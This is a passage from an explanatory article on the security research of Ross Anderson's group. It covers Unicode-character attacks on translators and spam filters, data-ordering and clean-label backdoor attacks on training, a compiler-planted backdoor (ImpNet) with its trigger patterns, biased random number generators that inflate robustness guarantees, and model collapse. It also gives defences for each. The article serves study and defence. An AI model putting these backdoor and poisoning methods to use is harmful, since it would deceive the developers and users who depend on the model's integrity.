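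The same changes could act as sponge examples and slow a model by at least a factor of two. Reordering was the most effective. Chinese characters in Russian text had caused a larger slowdown, but a person reading the text would not notice these changes.

### Cleaning the input

The attack depends on a difference between stored and displayed text, so one general defence is to give the model the text a person would see. Boucher and colleagues turned each input into an image, extracted the text with optical character recognition, and passed it to the translator. This stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most that used lookalikes. The defence doesn't require retraining the model.

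OCR makes mistakes on unaltered text too. It lowered the translator's score on such text by 6.2% on BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. It also adds computation to every request.

Cleaning the stored text takes less computation. Software can remove invisible characters, carry out the deletions, and put reordered text into the order shown on screen. Pajola and Conti had also found that simple input validation could prevent their attack. But some applications need the invisible characters. Persian, for instance, uses one in ordinary spelling. Lookalikes are the hardest to clean up, because someone has to decide which Unicode characters count as copies of others, and a Cyrillic letter is correct in a Russian sentence.

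### Do the text attacks still work?

Attacks that alter a message's characters still work on some spam filters. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) first checked whether altered messages would survive a real phone network. They sent ten messages with each kind of alteration from one phone to an Android phone and an iPhone. Invisible and lookalike characters arrived intact, but reordering failed because the sender's messaging app corrupted the control character it relies on before the message left the phone.

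They then tried the two surviving attacks on three spam-filtering apps. The apps correctly identified between 78.5% and 89.6% of unaltered spam, but only 40% to 46% of the altered messages. Putting a visible space inside suspicious words worked nearly as well, with the apps catching between 47% and 55%. These filters are therefore fragile in general, and invisible characters mainly help the spammer look respectable to the recipient. The researchers reported the problem to the developers six months before publication and received no reply. They tested small apps, so the results are weak evidence of how the large translation services or the newest language models would do.

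Salman and colleagues found that training a classifier on altered messages protected it against other changes of the same type, but left a substantial gap against lookalikes if the training had not included them. They got better results by combining several classifiers with different tokenisers and treating a message as spam if any one of them flagged it. That rule also produces more false positives, so they recommended using it carefully for traffic such as bank messages and login codes.

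### Search engines and program code

The technique works on any system that processes stored text while people look at the displayed version. In his doctoral thesis, *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, Boucher (2024) showed that hidden characters in web pages and queries could make commercial search engines return chosen results only to people whose queries contained those characters. This could help a disinformation campaign.

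Trojan Source, Boucher's 2021 project with Anderson, applied the idea to program code and involved no machine learning. Open-source projects rely on people to read new code before accepting it. An attacker can place reordering characters in comments and quoted text so that the reviewer sees one program while the compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can run, processes another. The attack worked in C, Java, Python, Rust and at least eight other languages. Boucher and Anderson delayed publication for 99 days while they warned the suppliers, and Boucher says the work led to patches for dozens of leading compilers, code editors and code repositories. A patch protects only the people who install it, so he also designed a compiler extension that adds a fingerprint of every source file to the finished program. If someone later discovers that a file was malicious, users can check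 whether their software contains it.

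## Attacks on training, compilers and random numbers, and the model collapse result

Sponge examples and invisible characters are attacks on a finished model, but Anderson's group also attacked the steps that produce one. In Archives of IT's *Professor Ross Anderson Full Interview Transcript* (2024), Anderson said that he and Shumailov had looked at "the whole supply chain of AI systems", including how developers collect data and divide it into batches, and which random number generators they use.

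### Why the order of training data matters

In stochastic gradient descent, random batches move the parameters in the right direction on average, though a single batch can be far off. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, used that variation against the model. They wrote the parameters after one epoch, a full pass through N batches of data, as

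θ_{N+1} = θ₁ − η Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ(θ₁) + η² Σⱼ Σ_{k<j} ∇²Lⱼ(θ₁) ∇L_k(θ₁) + higher-order terms

Here η is the step size, Lⱼ is the loss on batch j, ∇L is its gradient and ∇²L describes how the gradient changes with the parameters. The first sum is the same in any batch order, but the second depends on the order because it combines each batch with the ones before it.

In a simple example, a model has one parameter, starting at 0, and trains on two batches with losses θ²/2 and (θ − 1)². Their gradients are θ and 2(θ − 1), and the step size is 0.1. If the θ²/2 batch comes first, the parameter stays at 0 and the other batch then moves it to 0.20. In the reverse order, the parameter moves to 0.20 and then back to 0.18. The second-order term accounts for the whole difference of 0.02. This difference is small, but training takes thousands of steps, and an attacker can choose an order in which the differences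 add up.

The attacker can interfere in three ways. Reordering changes the sequence of the batches but not their contents. Reshuffling moves individual examples between batches, but each still appears once. Replacement repeats some examples and leaves others out.

A black-box attacker trains a small surrogate model on the same data. During the first epoch, the attacker stores the data and passes it on unchanged. After that, they rank it by the surrogate's loss and send it in a harmful order, such as easiest first, or alternating between the easiest and hardest that remain. The loss can stand in for the second-order term, which takes more computation, because a model usually has large gradients on examples it gets badly wrong. The surrogate can be much weaker than its target. For example, the researchers used LeNet-5 to attack ResNet-18.

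The table gives the range of test accuracy across four harmful orders. CIFAR-100 contains photographs in 100 classes, and AGNews contains news articles to sort by topic.

| Dataset | No attack | Batches reordered | Examples reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 78–80% | 26–31% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6% | 51–54% | 18–31% |
| AGNews | 90.9% | 90–92% | 57–89% |

Reshuffling does more damage because it can fill a batch entirely with easy or hard examples. The figures for reshuffling understate its effect because they are the best scores from each run, which came in the first epoch, before the attacker had changed anything. In almost all later epochs, the image models did no better than guessing.

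Reordering whole batches lowered test accuracy by 11 to 12 points on CIFAR-10 but barely changed it on AGNews. Accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training data stayed above 99%, so a developer who watched only that number would have missed the drop. When the researchers drew the data afresh each epoch, the two alternating orders reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy by at most 1.5 points. Much of the loss in the main test therefore probably came from replaying the data stored in the first epoch, rather than from the order itself.

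An attacker may also just want to waste the developer's time. In another test, the researchers attacked only during the tenth epoch and supplied randomly ordered data for the rest of the run. One of the reordering attacks still left the model 3 points worse at epoch 100.

On Light Blue Touchpaper, the group gave the example of a company that wants a secretly sexist credit-scoring system. It could collect data that fairly represented the population, then start the training with ten rich men and ten poor women. An auditor who examined the dataset would find nothing wrong. The experiments did not test this example.

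### Backdoors made from genuine data

To plant an ordinary backdoor, an attacker adds a mark to some training images and gives them all the same false label. The model learns to produce that label whenever it sees the mark. Shumailov and colleagues got a similar effect from unaltered images with correct labels. Training uses only the combined gradient of a batch, so the attacker can look for genuine images whose combined gradient is close to that of the altered ones:

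minimise over genuine batches X: ‖∇L(altered batch) − ∇L(X)‖

They drew 300 batches at random and used the closest match. On CIFAR-10, the white-box attack made the model give the attacker's label to 91% of images carrying the mark, and the black-box attack did so for 68%. Training on altered data achieved more than 99%. Accuracy on unmarked images hardly changed.

Those are the best results. They varied widely with the attacker's target label and depended on a conspicuous flag-like pattern covering the image. With a pattern of nine white lines, the white-box attack succeeded 22% to 34% of the time and the black-box attack 16% to 18%, compared with 10% for guessing. Anderson told his 2021 audience that this was the first attack to use clean data and clean labels, and that developers therefore needed alarms throughout the pipeline.

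### Who could change the order

An obvious objection is that an attacker would need access to the training system and could use it to alter the data or steal the model instead. Shumailov and colleagues replied by listing the components from which an attacker could work: the operating system that handles file requests, the disk, the software that samples the data, the storage manager in a distributed system, and the code that fetches data in advance. Some of the firms that run these components may have no other access to the model.

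The reply is strongest where the developer already checks the data. If a storage company alters an image, the file's digital fingerprint will no longer match, but all the fingerprints will match if the company sends genuine images in a harmful order. Altered data is the greater danger to a developer who doesn't check, because it gives a more reliable backdoor with less effort. A black-box attacker who reorders data also has to train a surrogate model during the run, which would be hard to do from inside a disk.

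As a partial remedy, a developer can easily generate the order on a trusted machine and check that the examples arrive in that order. Shumailov and colleagues similarly asked that developers be able to show a record of where the randomness that selects their data came from and who handled it. Such a record helps only if the random number generator is sound.

### A backdoor in the compiler

After training, a compiler usually translates the model into fast code for a particular chip. In *ImpNet* (2022), Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues planted a backdoor during this translation. Checks of the training data and the trained parameters can't find the backdoor, because the compiler adds it afterwards. The computer scientist Ken Thompson gave the classic warning about malicious compilers in 1984.

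Clifford and colleagues modified TVM, a widely used machine learning compiler. Their version adds a small detector for a secret pattern in the input. If the pattern is present, the compiled model gives the attacker's chosen output; otherwise it gives the normal one.

For text, the pattern can be the spacing between successive uses of the word "and". Seven gaps of up to nine words or word fragments each give 9⁷ possible patterns, about 4.8 million. The researchers' pattern did not occur anywhere in Wikipedia. They also made a version with blank braille characters, which look like spaces in many fonts. For images, they changed the colours in a patch of 10 by 10 pixels by one level, too little for a person to see. With three colour values per pixel, the patch has 300 values and 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, far too many for a defender to try.

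The backdoor worked every time and had no effect on ordinary inputs, because the detector is an ordinary program and the network doesn't have to learn anything. Having no effect on ordinary inputs also makes the backdoor very hard to find by testing. When the researchers examined an infected language model's machine code, they found about 600 extra lines in a function of 12,000. The names of the added functions were a clue, but anyone distributing a compiled model could remove the names.

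Clifford and colleagues described three ways the attack could reach a victim. A developer might download a model that someone else has compiled, install a compiler without checking its source code, or use a compiler whose maintainers have accepted a malicious contribution. They infected their own copy of TVM, so they did not test whether its maintainers would catch the change. As evidence that contributions can be dangerous, they cited a recent incident in which someone slipped a malicious component into PyTorch, a popular machine learning toolkit.

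One defence is to run the model twice, the second time with a little random noise added to the input. The noise destroys the pattern, so a completely different answer suggests a backdoor. This doubles the computation, and an attacker could design a pattern that survives noise. Reading the compiler's source code line by line would also work, but few people do it. A digital signature proves only who supplied the model, and that supplier may have used an infected compiler without knowing it.

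Clifford and colleagues concluded that the only real solution was provenance for every stage, including data, architecture, compiler and hardware. They urged users of safety-critical models to reject precompiled models and proprietary compilers that nobody can verify. They accepted that this might make models slower.

### Random numbers and robustness guarantees

Anderson had been interested in bad random numbers since the early 1980s. He recalled in the Archives of IT interview that a friend had encrypted an estate agency's email by combining it with the output of a simple random number generator. Anderson suspected this was insecure, and found that he could reconstruct the generator's output after guessing a few bytes of the message. It was a linear congruential generator, which multiplies the previous number by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the remainder after dividing by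 a third constant. The default generator in NumPy, a standard Python numerical library, is a modern adaptation of this method.

Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, tampered with that generator to undermine randomised smoothing, a method that guarantees a model's robustness. The method adds random noise to many copies of an input and counts how the model classifies them. If the noise follows a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with spread σ, no change to the input smaller than the following radius can alter the majority answer:

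R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most common and second most common answers, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. If p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, the guaranteed radius is 1.28σ. If an attacker makes the noise milder than it should be, so that the model appears to give the main answer 99% of the time and the other 1%, the certified radius rises to 2.33σ, although the model hasn't become any more robust.

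Dahiya and colleagues first replaced the Gaussian noise with noise of another shape. This badly distorted the guarantee but was fairly easy to detect. Their second attack changed one bit in every 64 of the random number generator's output. Software uses some of those bits to choose a slice of the bell curve, one to choose the sign, and the rest to choose a point within the slice. A small bias in the bits can therefore change the shape of the noise. This attack made a model seem up to 81 times more or less robust than it was.

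The altered generator still passed the tests recommended by NIST, the US standards agency, at their default settings. Engineers have long used these tests to check random numbers for cryptographic keys, but the tests don't check whether the numbers will follow a bell curve after conversion, which the robustness guarantee depends on. Dahiya and colleagues called for new standards and suggested that other methods, such as adding noise to protect privacy, might be vulnerable to similar attacks.

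As with ImpNet, the attacker has to control part of the victim's software. As a precedent, the US National Security Agency had pushed NIST to include a suspect random number generator in a cryptographic standard. Researchers had voiced doubts about it by 2005, but the security company RSA still made it the default in one of its products. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 confirmed that the agency had a programme to weaken encryption standards.

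### Model collapse

The best-known training failure the group studied happens without an attacker. In a 2023 preprint, *The Curse of Recursion*, they asked what would happen when most text online came from language models and new models were trained on it. They first called the failure "model dementia", but renamed it "model collapse" after a colleague whose father had suffered from dementia objected.

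Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, the version published in *Nature*, distinguish two stages. In early collapse, a model loses rare cases. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety. They identified three sources of error that can build up over the generations:

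- **Statistical error** comes from using a finite sample, which may miss rare cases. The researchers considered this the main source.
- **Expressivity error** occurs when a model can't represent the data, for instance when it fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks.
- **Approximation error** comes from the training method, which may not find the best parameters even with unlimited data.

*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the first with a die. If you roll a fair die ten times, there is about a 16% chance that no 2 appears. If none does, a new die that matches those rolls will never show a 2, and neither will any die copied from it.

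To see how variety is gradually lost, suppose we draw 100 numbers from a Gaussian, fit a new Gaussian to them by maximum likelihood, draw 100 numbers from that one, and repeat. The maximum likelihood fit is the curve that makes the sample most probable, and its variance is on average 99/100 of the previous Gaussian's. After 100 generations the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original. In a typical run it is lower, about 13%, because a few runs with large variances raise the average.

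The theorem in *Nature* uses a different estimator, which is correct on average. The expected variance then stays constant, but the variance in any one run still shrinks to zero with probability 1. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally found in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) that the number of generations it takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word appeared in the original text.

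For their language experiment, Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. This reduced its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, from 115 to 34. They then had the model write a continuation for every passage, trained the next generation on those continuations, and repeated the process.

With no real text after the first generation, performance fell by what they call "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise of 20 to 28 points or a rise from 20 to 28. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance degraded only slightly. In one example, given a passage about medieval church towers, the original model wrote about architecture and the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Discouraging repetition did not help and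 doubled the perplexity.

Anderson compared the process to training a music model on Mozart, which produces music like Salieri's, and then training the next model on that music. He predicted that the output would be gibberish by about GPT-7 or GPT-8. The experiment only weakly supports a forecast about models that large, especially since keeping a tenth of the real data prevented most of the harm.

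Anderson nevertheless listed model collapse in his CV under adversarial machine learning, beside the data ordering and randomness attacks. His definition of security engineering covered error and mischance as well as malice. Stajano (2025), in *Ross John Anderson*, presents the result as part of Anderson's habit of studying "Security and X" with new subjects as X, the last of which was AI. The work also resembled his research on security economics, which was often about people who create risks that others bear. On Light Blue Touchpaper, the group compared machine-written text to plastic in the oceans.

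### Does keeping real data prevent collapse?

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that earlier studies had mostly discarded the old data at every generation, whereas in practice training sets grow as machine-written text is added to the human text already there. They trained a series of small language models on children's stories and found that the models got steadily worse when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but stayed as good or improved when it was added to the earlier data.

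Accumulating data also made the training set larger, so the researchers ran a control in which the training set grew by the same amount but was entirely synthetic. Those models still got worse, though more slowly, so the protection came from keeping the original data.

They explained this with a simple linear model in which each generation adds some error. If synthetic data replaces all the earlier data, the errors add up as 1 + 1 + 1 + …, without limit. If data accumulates, each generation's data is a smaller share of the total, and the errors add up as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds about 1.64. In the all-synthetic control, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows slowly but has no limit.

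A correction by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025), *Author Correction*, clarified the disagreement by fixing a mistake in the *Nature* paper's description of its mathematics. The mathematics covers only the case where each generation trains solely on the latest model's output. The theorem is therefore compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result, which concerns a different situation.

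Part of the remaining dispute is about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider it avoided if a model's error stays within a limit. But in their test on photographs of faces, the error kept rising slowly even when data accumulated, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. Under the definition in *Nature*, losing rare details is early collapse. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) notes recent calls for finer definitions, and treats shrinking variance as inevitable when synthetic data replaces all other data.

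Researchers also haven't settled how much real data is enough to prevent collapse. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) cites an experiment in which the image generator Stable Diffusion collapsed after repeated retraining on faces it had generated, even though synthetic images made up as little as 3% of the mixture. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still lists a very small share of real data and a poor starting model as risks.

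Synthetic data is not harmful in itself. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories that Gerstgrasser and colleagues treated as their "real" data, and small models learned to write coherent English from them. By September 2026, *It's All Training* (2026) had proposed a fully synthetic recipe for training language models. Choosing a good model to write the training text is different from training each new generation of models on whatever is online.

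Developers who scrape training text from the web need to know which of it people wrote. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) proposes using detectors, but *Learning by Surprise* (2024) warns that reliable signs of a text's origin are disappearing as machine-written text spreads. Shumailov and colleagues wanted AI companies to share information about what their models had produced. They expected that otherwise, firms that had scraped the web before language models became popular would have an advantage.
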